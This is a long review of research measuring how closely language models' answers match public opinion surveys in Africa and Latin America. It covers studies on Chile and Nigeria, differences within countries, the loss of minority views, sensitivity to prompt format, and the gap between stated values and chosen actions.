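| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.238 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 | 0.255 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.209 |

Users who mention their country therefore get answers only slightly closer to their compatriots' views, or slightly further away with Qwen. It is debatable whether this is a fault, because someone who says they are Kenyan has not asked for the average Kenyan's opinion. Gemini's figures also exclude the many questions it declined or hedged on, and it gave a usable answer to only 79 per cent of the prediction prompts.

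All four models changed their answers far more than they improved them. This is partly because the models gave a single answer to each question, while people within a country disagree. Suppose 60 per cent of Colombians say yes to a question. A model that answers no is 0.6 away from them, and one that answers yes is 0.4 away. Switching from no to yes moves the model across the whole scale but brings it only 0.2 closer. No single answer could get closer than 0.4, so some of the distance that remains after a good prediction is not error.

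Religion was the easiest subject. With the prediction wording, GPT-5.4 and Qwen each came 0.187 closer to the survey answers on religion and science, and Gemini came 0.175 closer. The questions with the largest gains were about belief in God, the importance of God, freedom versus security, the environment versus economic growth, and worries about war or terrorism. The models had difficulty with questions about trust and democracy, and also with those about the fairness of elections and whether corrupt officials are held to account. Qwen's predictions on democracy and trust were slightly worse than its default answers.

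Some errors were specific to Latin America. GPT-5.4 predicted that Argentines and Colombians would be slightly more optimistic about science and technology than the world average, but they are less optimistic. It also overstated how much Argentines favour equality between men and women. For several countries where people have little trust in institutions, it predicted answers closer to the middle.

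### A Chilean survey and its simulated twins

In a test limited to Chile, however, trust in institutions was the easiest subject to simulate. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) used a survey of 1,482 adults, interviewed face to face in August and September 2024 by the Centro de Estudios Públicos, a Chilean research institute. The study simulated each respondent from region, age, sex, education, occupation and similar traits, and a second version added political interest and ideology. Four models and 16 questions produced 189,696 simulated profiles. A consultancy and a research lab funded the work.

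This is a stricter test than matching a public's overall percentages, because each twin has to give the same answer as a particular person. GPT-4o's twins answered correctly 94 per cent of the time on trust in political parties and 89 per cent of the time on trust in Congress. A separate analysis of GPT-4o-mini used a combined score for correctness. Compared with a question on the current state of the economy, the score was 40 percentage points higher for trust in parties, 18 points lower for whether democracy is always preferable to authoritarian rule, and 13 points lower for whether the economy will improve over the next year.

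The high scores mean less than they seem to. González-Bustamante and colleagues report precision as well as accuracy. For each answer, precision is the share of twins giving it whose human counterparts also gave it. The overall figure is the average of these shares, weighted by how common each answer is among the human respondents. If all the twins give the same answer, and a share p of the human respondents gave it, then accuracy is p. Precision for that answer is also p, its weight is p, and the other answers add nothing, so overall precision is p². The table compares this prediction with the published figures for GPT-4o.

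| Trust in | Accuracy | Precision if all twins answer alike | Published precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political parties | 0.940 | 0.884 | 0.883 |
| Congress | 0.893 | 0.797 | 0.797 |
| Television | 0.821 | 0.674 | 0.680 |
| Courts | 0.820 | 0.672 | 0.707 |
| Government | 0.807 | 0.651 | 0.711 |

On trust in parties and Congress, GPT-4o appears to have given every simulated Chilean the same answer, since the figures fit that pattern almost exactly. The answer was usually right because nearly all real Chileans agreed. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick have the same scores as GPT-4o for parties, which suggests that they also gave a uniform answer. The models' answers reflected Chileans' widespread distrust of parties but did not identify the few who trust them. Answers about trust in the courts and the government varied somewhat among the simulated Chileans.

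This also explains why the Chilean results seem to contradict those of Wedgwood and colleagues. Chileans' distrust of their parties is a single well-known fact, whereas predicting trust across 13 countries requires information about how the countries differ and which institutions each public trusts.

Giving the models more information about each person hardly helped. In a pilot with 13 models on the state of the economy, adding political interest and ideology raised accuracy for five models and lowered it for seven. The highest accuracy was 55 per cent. GPT-4o-mini's twins matched people aged 45 to 59 better than those under 30, by 3.4 points, with no clear difference between men and women or between town and countryside. The researchers did not test for differences by education or class. Citing a 2024 article by Yao Qu and Jue Wang on biases in simulated opinion, they warn that models' training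 data may contain too little about local contexts for them to represent some populations well.

### Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro questions

Hu and colleagues tested 45 models on 20 datasets, including both regional surveys, with up to 500 questions from each. Afrobarometer's ninth round covered 39 African countries, while the 59 countries in the study by Jian and colleagues include only eight from Africa, four of them south of the Sahara. But in the main version of Hu and colleagues' test, each target combines all of a survey's respondents, so a model had to predict the answers of Africans or Latin Americans in general and could do well without predicting how answers differ between Kenya and Senegal.

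The five best models did relatively well on Afrobarometer and a collection of American opinion polls. The models were generally better at predicting stated opinions and attitudes than choices, such as which gamble to take or whom to save in an accident. GeoPoll's simulated Kenyans, who were asked what they ate and whether they had received aid, also did poorly.

A statistical analysis of the raw errors gives a less favourable picture of Africa. It measures error as the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the prediction to be right, and adjusts for the model and for how divided people were. Compared with Afrobarometer, the error was lower by

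- 2.6 percentage points for the European Social Survey
- 3.7 points for Latinobarómetro
- 10.8 points for the American polls.

Latin Americans in general were thus about as easy to predict as Europeans, and both were much harder to predict than Americans. This is compatible with the good result for Afrobarometer because the main score compares a model's error with the error from spreading guesses evenly over the options, which is large wherever most people choose the same answer.

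How divided people are also affects which models do well. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after their developers tuned them to follow instructions. Tuning improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed, but worsened them where opinion was most divided. A tuned chatbot is therefore better suited to predicting Chileans' widespread distrust of parties than their answers to a question that splits them several ways. Larger models usually predicted better, while extra reasoning before answering made almost no difference.

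Predictions were also less accurate for specific groups than for whole populations. This part of the test used questions from five surveys, including the African and Latin American ones, on which groups' answers differ most. The five leading models' scores fell by 9.9 points when groups were defined by religiosity, but by only 1.2 points when they were defined by gender. Naming a country helped most on questions about religion, so a model may predict that Kenyans are religious and still misjudge how devout Kenyans differ from others.

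## Differences within countries that national averages hide

Suppose a country is split evenly between two groups, and 90 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other agree with a statement, so the national figure is 60 per cent. A model that answers 60 per cent matches the national figure exactly but is 30 points off for each group. A model that answers 90 per cent is 30 points off nationally, but its average error across the two groups is also 30 points, because it is exactly right for the first group and 60 points off for the second. Any single answer between 30 and 90 per cent has the same average error. A national comparison therefore favours an answer of 60 per cent, even though that figure describes neither group. A model can achieve a lower average error only by giving a different answer for each group.

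### Nigeria by religion and residence

Nigeria's national average for trust in people of other faiths hides a gap between Christians and Muslims, who make up roughly 50 and 48 per cent of the population. According to Afrobarometer's *Nigerians view religious leaders as more trustworthy, less corrupt than public institutions*, 51 per cent of Nigerians trust members of other faiths somewhat or a lot, but the figure is 70 per cent among Muslims and 37 per cent among Christians. A model that predicted 51 per cent for both groups would be 19 points too low for Muslims and 14 too high for Christians.

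The Hausa speakers in the Columbia study by Kazemi and colleagues are probably mostly Muslim, so on a question like this one, a perfect estimate of national opinion would look almost 20 points wrong when compared with their answers.

Muslims and Christians are much closer on other questions. In the same survey, 77 per cent of Muslims and 68 per cent of Christians said that communities are stronger when they include people of different ethnic groups, races or religions. Answers also depend on the type of question. Across the country, 83 per cent of Nigerians would like having neighbours of another religion or would not care, so many evidently accept such neighbours without trusting them.

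Opinion also varies with where people live, their religion and their schooling. Trust in religious leaders is 60 per cent nationally, 67 per cent in rural areas, 77 per cent among Muslims and 82 per cent among people with no formal education. These groups overlap because the largely Muslim north is poorer and has less schooling than the south, so the figures do not show which trait matters most.

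Afrobarometer highlights religion, education and location here rather than ethnic group. Religion partly substitutes for ethnicity, since most Hausa are Muslim and most Igbo are Christian, but the Yoruba include many of both. Sample size is one reason it is hard to divide the results by ethnic group. Afrobarometer's *Summary of results* (2021), which presents Nigerian findings by gender and by urban or rural residence, draws on 1,599 interviews and has a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. An ethnic group that made up a tenth of the sample would have 160 respondents and a margin of nearly 8 points. Nigeria has more than 250 ethnic groups, and most are far smaller than a tenth of the population.

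### Indigenous identity and religion in Bolivia and Guatemala

Oxfam's *Informe nacional encuesta mundial valores Bolivia 2019* (2019), the national report on the World Values Survey, breaks down trust in organisations and institutions by sex, age and whether respondents belong to an indigenous people. The model studies described so far treat Bolivia's population as a single group.

The survey's comparison probably understates the differences, because the Spanish-only interviews left out Bolivians who speak only Quechua or Aymara. The size of the indigenous group also depends on how the question is worded. In the 2001 census, 62 per cent of Bolivians aged 15 or over identified with an indigenous people. In 2012, after the wording changed, about 41 per cent did. A researcher testing a model on "indigenous Bolivians" would first have to decide which of these populations to use.

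The main survey also covers differences by age only partly, because it starts at 18. The Bolivian team therefore surveyed adolescents separately, and Oxfam's *Valores sociales Bolivia 2024* (2024) describes both surveys. Scores based on the main survey alone can't show how well a model matches Bolivian teenagers.

Guatemala is divided by religion almost as evenly as Nigeria. In Pew's 2013–14 survey of religion in Latin America, about half of Guatemalan adults were Catholic and about two-fifths were Protestant, most of them evangelical. Across the region, Protestants went to church more often than Catholics and were more opposed to abortion and homosexuality. But large majorities of both groups in Guatemala opposed same-sex marriage, so the gap between them on that question cannot be very wide. A model that supports same-sex marriage by default would be far from both groups, so separating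 them would show little more than the national average does.

### How much variation lies within ethnic groups

*Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2017) measured how closely ethnicity and values go together, using survey data on norms, values and attitudes from 76 countries. Ethnic identity predicted people's answers, but far more of the variation lay within ethnic groups than between them. Countries with more ethnic diversity were not more diverse in their values.

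*Diverse countries, diverse cultures* (American Economic Association, 2017), a summary of a research paper for general readers, explains how values can vary within a country even when its ethnic groups are alike. If 30 per cent of people in every ethnic group say you need to be careful about trusting others, people disagree within each group but the groups don't differ from one another. The summary describes Egypt as having many ethnic groups but fairly uniform values, and Germany as having little ethnic diversity but varied values. Ethnicity has a stronger influence on people's answers in some countries, including India and Thailand.

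Group averages can differ widely even when most of the variance lies within groups. For a yes-or-no question, the variance of the answers is p(1 − p), where p is the share who say yes. In the invented country at the start of this section, the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 within the first group and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 within the second, an average of 0.15. Only the remaining 0.09, or 37.5 per cent of the total, lies between the groups, although their averages are 60 points apart. The table repeats the calculation for two of the Nigerian questions, treating Muslims and Christians as equal halves of the population.

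| Question | First group | Second group | Share of variance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 30% | 37.5% |
| Trust people of other faiths (Muslims, Christians) | 70% | 37% | 11% |
| Diverse communities are stronger (Muslims, Christians) | 77% | 68% | 1% |

Nearly nine-tenths of the variance in trust in other faiths lies within the two religions, yet a model that ignored religion would still misjudge each group's trust by a wide margin. The finding by Desmet and colleagues is therefore compatible with large ethnic gaps on particular questions. But it suggests that dividing a national sample by ethnicity on every question is a poor approach. It also counts against describing a simulated person by ethnic group alone, because being Quechua or Yoruba is usually a weak predictor of a person's answers.

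Other ways of grouping people may not be much more useful for general purposes. *The Cultural Divide*, a study by Desmet and Wacziarg, used American survey data from 1972 to 2016 to compare groups defined in 11 ways, including religion, ethnic origin, income, region and education. It found extremely small differences between groups. These findings may not apply to Nigeria, where religion is more closely tied to region and ethnic group than in the United States.

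Desmet and colleagues also found that where ethnicity and values overlap more, civil conflict is more likely and governments provide fewer public goods. In these countries, a national average describes the fewest people, and mistaking one group's opinion for the nation's could do the most harm.

### The case for comparing countries

The best argument for comparing countries is that people's answers differ more between countries than between groups within them. Jian and colleagues, whose study of 59 countries found that models imitated people in richer countries more accurately, tested this argument using only the survey data. They paired groups that differed in one trait but matched on the others, such as men and women of the same age in one country, and averaged the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups' answers over all the questions.

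| Trait that differs | Mean divergence | How often a pair from different countries is further apart |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.478 | – |
| Education | 0.288 | 82% |
| Income | 0.281 | 85% |
| Age | 0.272 | 85% |
| Sex | 0.214 | 92% |

The last column converts the study's effect sizes into percentages. A random pair of groups that differ in country is further apart than a random pair that differ in education about 82% of the time.

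The reported divergences look too large. The average divergence between men and women is slightly above 0.21, which is roughly the divergence between a public that splits 90 to 10 on a yes-or-no question and one that splits 40 to 60. This may be due to chance, because some of the groups are very small, or the figures may be square roots of the divergence. Neither explanation would change the order of the traits. But if the figures are square roots, the divergence between countries would be about five times that between the sexes, rather than about twice.

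The comparison did not include ethnicity, religion or residence. Based on the results of Desmet and colleagues, ethnicity would probably rank well below country in most places. Religion's rank is harder to guess, because the gap in the Nigerian data is wide on one question and narrow on another. The country average also includes pairs as different as Canada and Egypt, so it does not show that Kenyans differ more from Zimbabweans than Nigerian Muslims differ from Nigerian Christians.

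Comparing whole countries is still a sensible first step, since survey organisations design their samples to be nationally representative. A poor national match is reliable evidence that a model's values differ from those of many people in the country, but a good match is much weaker evidence that most people there share the model's values, especially where two large groups disagree.

### Models asked to answer for particular groups

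WorldValuesBench, the test by Zhao and colleagues, includes a smaller set of questions for checking subgroups. This set uses the first three questions from each of 12 subjects and divides respondents by continent, urban or rural residence, and four levels of education into 48 groups, 46 of which had enough people. For each question, it includes a sample of five people's answers per group.

Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo matched urban respondents better than rural ones when they counted only questions on which the model came within 0.1 of the human answers. They also grouped respondents by education, but their discussion of subgroups gives no result for it. The urban–rural result pools respondents from around the world. Each group supplies five answers per question, so rural Africans with primary schooling or none contribute five of the roughly 110 rural answers, the same as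 rural North Americans with degrees. Africa is also a single category that includes both Nigeria and Egypt.

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral-8x7B came closer to the human answers when told each person's country, residence and schooling. With the same information, two smaller models, Alpaca and Vicuna, moved further from the human answers and did worse than guesses spread evenly over the options.

*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) reused these questions with invented people. The study combined levels of ten values, such as religiosity, trust and national pride, in every possible way, which gave 93,312 profiles. An open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20B, then wrote a description of a person to fit each profile, with a name, age, occupation and plausible country. According to the paper, the invented people's answers broadly followed the patterns of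 the human groups.

The profiles covered every combination of values equally, but most of the people the model invented came from North America and Europe, and the United States was the most common country. About 21 per cent worked in education, 13 per cent in social services or for non-profits, and 9 per cent in technology. Most were in their thirties or forties. A market researcher who let the model choose its own respondents would therefore get many teachers and probably few farmers. For a study of Kenya or Bolivia, the researcher would need to specify respondents' locations, occupations and ages from census data.

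A model can get every group's percentages right and still miss how opinions go together. Nigerian Muslims, for example, are more likely than other Nigerians to trust both religious leaders and people of other faiths. A model could give the right national figure for each question but treat the two as unrelated. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of error on 193 World Values Survey questions, using ten groups: men, women, two age groups, liberals, conservatives, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans and people from the Middle East.

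For each pair of questions with ordered answers, the team calculated how strongly the groups' average answers rose and fell together. They did this for the survey and for each method of simulating the groups, then correlated each method's results with the survey's. Two random halves of the human data agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.999. Persona prompts to Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, reached only 0.158, and OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the same model trained on Reddit posts from forums about each group, reached 0.090.

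OpinionGPT nevertheless came closer to the human percentages on individual questions for most groups. The persona prompts better matched how opinions fit together, though neither method did this well, so which method looks better depends on what a study measures. When Williams and colleagues combined questions into 12 subjects, the persona prompts improved to 0.240 and OpinionGPT fell to about zero.

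These results come from one small model, and the correlations compare averages for ten groups, not individual people's answers. None of the groups is African, and the Latin American group combines every participating country in the region, including Uruguay and Guatemala.

### Why minority opinions disappear

In the same test, the model's answers without a persona were already less varied than people's, and persona prompts reduced the variety further. When a prompt named a group, the model often gave the same answer every time. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, found a similar loss of minority opinion when they asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 to answer for American groups. They used two questions from a 2020 election survey, on when the law should permit abortion and what the government should do about unauthorised immigrants.

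Li and colleagues propose that models leave out minority views because training rewards correct guesses. Suppose a share p of a group holds one of two opinions, and a model guesses that opinion with probability q. Its chance of matching a randomly chosen member is

r = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

The more often a model gives the majority answer to a two-option question, the more likely it is to match a random member of the group, so the best strategy for matching is always to give that answer. Among Nigerian Muslims, 70 per cent trust people of other faiths. A model that says "trust" 70 per cent of the time matches a random member with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A model that always says "trust" matches with a probability of 0.70, even though it never gives the answer of the other 30 per cent.

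The same strategy can produce an accurate national figure even when the estimates for each group are badly wrong. In a simulated Nigeria where each person gives the most common answer among people of their religion, every Muslim would trust other faiths and no Christian would. Muslims make up 48 per cent of the population, so the national figure would be about 48 per cent, only three points below the real one, but the model would be 30 points too high for Muslims and 37 too low for Christians. This model lacks what Li and colleagues call structural consistency, which means that the proportions should stay accurate however finely one divides the population. They found serious failures of structural consistency in the American data.

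Their explanation fits some stages of training better than others. When a model first learns to predict text, it does best by matching the proportions in that text, because training heavily penalizes giving almost no probability to a word that then appears. The reward for always choosing the majority answer seems more likely to come from later training, in which the developer scores whole replies. This would fit Hu and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning worsened predictions where opinion was most divided. Li and colleagues also note that developers' safeguards may keep models from expressing some views that people hold.

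Minority views may instead be missing from the model's answers because they are too rare in the training text. If so, adding more writing by rural Nigerians or Aymara speakers should restore their opinions. If the cause is the reward for correct guesses, the extra text might only teach the model each group's majority answer more accurately.

Neither of these studies tested an African or Latin American ethnic group. None of the earlier tests involving Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo or Mapuche people compared a model with two ethnic groups from the same country on the same value questions, so they cannot show whether a model can distinguish Yoruba from Igbo opinion. Among these studies, the only evidence on the values of Nigerian subgroups concerns age and sex, and the model that Benkler and colleagues tested captured almost none of the differences by age and sex.

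## Whether the measurements are stable

All these comparisons treat a model's answers as a property of the model. But if the answers change when a researcher reverses the order of the options or asks for a word instead of a number, the model's distance from Kenya or Chile depends partly on those choices. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind most research of this kind:

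- Stability: the results stay the same when the format of a question changes but its meaning does not.
- Extrapolability: a model that matches a culture on a few issues also matches it on others.
- Steerability: prompts can reliably make a model represent a named culture.

The tests used five leading models of the time: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. Nearly all the tests were run with the models' randomness set to zero, so that changes in the answers would come from changes in the prompt.

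### Reordered options and rewritten cover letters

Khan and colleagues tested stability directly with 180 four-option questions from GlobalOpinionQA, the set built by Durmus and colleagues, using answers from 15 countries, including Nigeria, Brazil and Mexico. They listed the options in ascending or descending order and asked each model for either the number of an option or its full text. They then compared the average shift in each model's answers with the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shifts were often larger, so reversing the order of the options could change a model's answers by more than a country typically differs from the international average.

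For an indirect test, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. The five models then rated 600 pairs of letters. Changing the task altered some preferences much more than others. Asking for reasons before the rating had an effect of 0.770 on preferences about long-term orientation and only 0.015 on those about power distance. Some of the changes were substantive. One prompt cast the model as a hiring manager at "an organization focused on improvement and progress", who might reasonably prefer letters with a long-term outlook, while others cast it as a career coach or a job applicant.

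### Extrapolation and country prompts

Khan and colleagues tested extrapolability by having the models answer Hofstede's questionnaire as people from 65 countries. They grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then regrouped them using fewer dimensions and measured how well the two groupings agreed. Agreement was close to chance with only a few dimensions but rose above 0.8 with most of them, on a scale where 1 means identical groupings.

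The published human scores behaved in much the same way, so this result reflects Hofstede's dimensions as much as the models. The study also gave each model only 13 of the countries, so some apparent differences between countries may be differences between models. But the warning against extrapolation fits other evidence. Uruguay, for example, was among GPT's closest matches in the Harvard study but not on the cultural map.

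To test steerability, the team told the models to answer as a typical person from each of the same 15 countries. They also tried a second prompt, optimised by a program, that included example answers. They then divided the average distance between models and publics by the average distance between one public and another. The ratio was 6.14 with the plain instruction and 1.94 with the optimised prompt. On average, then, a country's public was closer in opinion to another country's public than to a model prompted to represent it.

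The figure of 6.14 is hard to accept. If 0.114 is the usual spread of national averages on a question, two countries typically differ by about 0.16 (0.114 × √2). A gap 6.14 times as large would be 0.99, nearly the whole scale, and national averages are rarely close enough to either end for that. The figure of 1.94 implies a more plausible gap of about 0.31.

A ratio slightly above 1 does not necessarily mean that a prompt failed. For example, two countries with averages of 0.45 and 0.55 are 0.10 apart. A model that has to pick one of four options, at 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, can get no closer than 0.12 to either average, so even the best possible answers give a ratio of about 1.2.

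### Reasoning, sampling and the choice of measure

The same model can look close to Americans or far from them depending on how a researcher collects its answers. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026), Jindřich Libovický gave 143 World Values Survey questions to four small open models. He asked for either a number alone or written reasoning followed by a number, and he either took the most probable text or averaged many sampled replies. The table shows the mean squared difference from American respondents' averages, with answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

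| Model | Number only, most probable | Number only, sampled | Reasoning first, most probable | Reasoning first, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

For comparison, the difference between the American and British publics was 0.009, and between the German and Iranian publics 0.069. Mistral was either about as close to Americans as some Western publics are to one another, or much further from them than Germans are from Iranians. The ranking of the models also changed, with Qwen the closest of the four in the first column and the furthest in the next two.

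Sampling brought every model closer to the American averages, partly because high and low answers offset each other when averaged. Suppose a country averages 6 on a ten-point question, and a model has a 60 per cent chance of answering 10 and a 40 per cent chance of answering 1. Its most probable answer is four points too high, but the average of many samples is about 6.4.

The result also depends on how distance is measured. When Llama gave numbers only, sampling moved it closer to Americans by squared difference, which fell from 0.098 to 0.073, but further away by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which rose from 1.71 to 2.99. Across all the tests, the two measures had a correlation of 0.465.

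Libovický also checked whether the models' answers correlate with each other as people's do, for example whether support for a larger role for religion goes with traditional views on motherhood. On this measure, human populations differed from each other by 0.64 to 0.95. Mistral's best setting in the table differed from Americans by 1.62, because its answers correlated too strongly.

In one paper, stable estimates of the squared difference needed about 100 samples per question. Most earlier studies used between one and ten, and the Columbia study of Hausa, Shona and other languages used three. The paper with the 100-sample estimate tested four small, old models and included no African or Latin American populations, so its figures cannot be used to correct any particular result for those regions.

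### Forced choices and refusals

Two years earlier, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) had raised similar doubts using the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz with 62 statements and no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models, ten had instructed the models to choose an option. Without that instruction, three of the four GPT versions tested never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant model gave no valid answer about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides.

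The team then compared forced multiple-choice answers with essays, blog posts and similar texts in which the model had to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in multiple choice to mostly disagreeing in the written texts on 19 statements, and Mistral 7B did so on 23. Neither model switched the other way on any statement, so multiple choice seems to have encouraged agreement. If the same happens with the World Values Survey, a model may look more traditional on statements that express a traditional view, such as the duty to care for an ill parent. It could then appear closer to the Kenyan public than it does in its essays.

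Small changes in wording also had large effects. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". The second answer matches that of most Americans.

Forcing a model to choose can even create a ranking of countries. Earlier research had reported that GPT-4o valued American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. Khan and colleagues asked the model whose life it would rather save, for every pair of 11 countries. It favoured some nationalities when it had no neutral option, but chose "no preference" for every pair when that option was available. They recommend that researchers register their designs in advance, because otherwise a team can pick the format that gives the result it wants.

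Some newer models still refuse many survey questions. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked ten models questions from the European Social Survey, repeating each question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.7 refused or gave an invalid answer 20.8 per cent of the time, compared with 8.5 per cent for Opus 4.6, 4.6 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.8 per cent for Mistral Large. To compare the models fairly, the researchers dropped eight questions that at least one model never answered, many of them controversial. This lowered GPT-5.5's average match with European respondents from 0.607 to 0.581 and barely changed Opus 4.7's. Answers also varied when questions were repeated. Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times on 77 per cent of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15 per cent.

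### Option order and unlabelled scales

Among harmless changes to a prompt, reordering the options seems to affect a model's answers most. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) changed questions on values and politics, including some from the World Values Survey, in seven ways and gave the versions to Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. They scored consistency as the share of versions on which a model gave its most common answer. Consistency was 0.93 when they replaced words with synonyms, 0.89 when they paraphrased the instruction, 0.77 when they relabelled the options and only 0.33 when they reordered them. Reordering also reduced consistency to 0.49 on factual questions, where a competent model should keep its answer, so the scoring of reordered answers may have exaggerated the effect.

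Other tests do confirm that the order of the options matters. *QSTN* (2025), a paper on software for giving questionnaires to models, reports that all nine models in an earlier experiment by the same team favoured an option more when it came last. Llama 3.1 8B chose one option over 20 times as often in last place as in first. Larger models were steadier. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, likewise found larger models steadier on 206 World Values Survey questions, whether they took the answers from token probabilities or from generated text. They also found that token probabilities can mislead because a letter with a space before it is a different token from the letter alone. Reading the wrong one could change the answer to more than half the questions.

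The way a prompt presents a response scale can reverse the ranking of countries. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small models simulate respondents from the 30 countries of the European Social Survey. For most questions, the prompt gave the scale only as a range of numbers, without saying what the ends meant. On one item, about whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, a low number means strong agreement. The correlation between simulated and real national averages was −0.82, so tolerant countries tended to get answers that the survey counts as intolerant.

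Ten of the 11 items with reversed rankings had scales that ran in this unexpected direction. When Wang labelled both ends of the scale in words in a follow-up test, the models largely stopped reversing the rankings. They had evidently associated roughly the right attitudes with each country but misread the numbers. A study that uses unlabelled scales could get reversed rankings for Nigeria and Uruguay for the same reason.

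### Which findings survive

Human answers also shift with wording and order. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), 47 Americans answered five questions twice, with the options in a different order, and repeated their choice only 69 per cent of the time. But these inconsistencies largely cancel out across a national sample. When Wang split each European sample into random halves, the two sets of national averages had a correlation of 0.98. More runs do not remove a model's bias towards the last option, because it affects every run. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) compared models with people directly and found that models' answers generally did not shift as people's do, and that they changed in response to things that don't affect people's answers, such as typing errors.

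A model's answers can change a lot without changing which country is closest, so unstable answers don't necessarily undermine the survey comparisons. On a single question, the closer of two countries changes only when the model crosses the midpoint between them. In Pew's 2019 survey, 7 per cent of Nigerians and 72 per cent of Americans said society should accept homosexuality, so the midpoint is 39.5. If a new format moves a model from 95 to 70 per cent, it is still much closer to Americans. For Mexico and Brazil, at 69 and 67 per cent, the midpoint is 68, so a move from 70 to 66 changes the closer country from Mexico to Brazil.

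Röttger and colleagues found that rewording the question moved GPT-3.5 and Mistral further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test, yet both models always stayed in the left-wing, libertarian quarter. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites research by David Rozado in which models' political leanings kept the same direction across different tests. In *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), Asseri and Asseri gave Hofstede's questionnaire to JEV in eight ways. JEV returns only probabilities, and its Saudi and American personas differed in the same direction every time. Durmus and colleagues found that shuffling the answer options had little effect on which countries their model resembled.

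The tilt towards richer and more Western publics also appears with different models, measures and questionnaires. Wightman and colleagues found it within Europe, using a survey that models are less likely to have memorised than the World Values Survey. These studies are not fully independent, since the models were trained on similar text and most of the comparisons use the same wave of one survey. A model can also show a consistent tilt even if its values are far from those of every public.

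The evidence therefore supports only the broad conclusion that, by default, most models' values are closer to those of rich Western publics than to those of the sub-Saharan publics surveyed, especially on religion and sexual morality. Much of Latin America falls in between. The evidence does not support a precise ranking of countries within either region, such as Uruguay ahead of Argentina.

A gap on a single question means little until it has been tested in several formats. The gap on homosexuality partly meets that standard, because GPT-4o gave the same extreme rating under every wording in the twelve-model replication. Small score differences between model versions are also uncertain. On the questions that all ten models answered, GPT-5.2 scored 0.591 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.581, but Wightman and colleagues used only one English wording, and a different one might reverse the order.

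### From survey answers to advice

People are more likely to ask a chatbot whether to take in an elderly parent than to ask it to rate the importance of family from 1 to 4. A model's survey answers are a weak guide to how it responds to such practical questions. Shen, Singh and colleagues wrote scenarios of this kind for World Values Survey questions and had models rate two possible actions. Correlations between a model's survey answers and its ratings were mostly 0.1 to 0.3.

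Huang and colleagues took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and gave ten models a choice of actions that expressed different values. The correlation between the models' questionnaire scores and their choices was 0.32. It was 0.41 for the Americans in the study, so people also show a gap between their stated values and their choices. Rewording the prompt changed the questionnaire scores by 9.3 per cent on average and the choices by only 2.5 per cent. The ten models, five American and five Chinese, also made almost identical choices overall, although their questionnaire scores differed somewhat. Some of that agreement may have arisen because certain options were better advice.

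Some evidence suggests that survey answers predict models' actions less well in African settings. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) asked seven models whether they agreed with each of 56 values in a given country and situation, then had them choose between an action that expressed the value and one that opposed it. On health in Nigeria, for example, GPT-4o-mini rejected the value of social power but chose the action that expressed it. The table shows how well values and actions agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

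| Model | United States | Nigeria | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

Five of the seven models scored lower for both African countries than for the United States. But the scores overstate the problem because they exclude the many cases in which a model endorsed a value and then acted on it. GPT-4o-mini's statements and actions conflicted in only 15 per cent of all cases.

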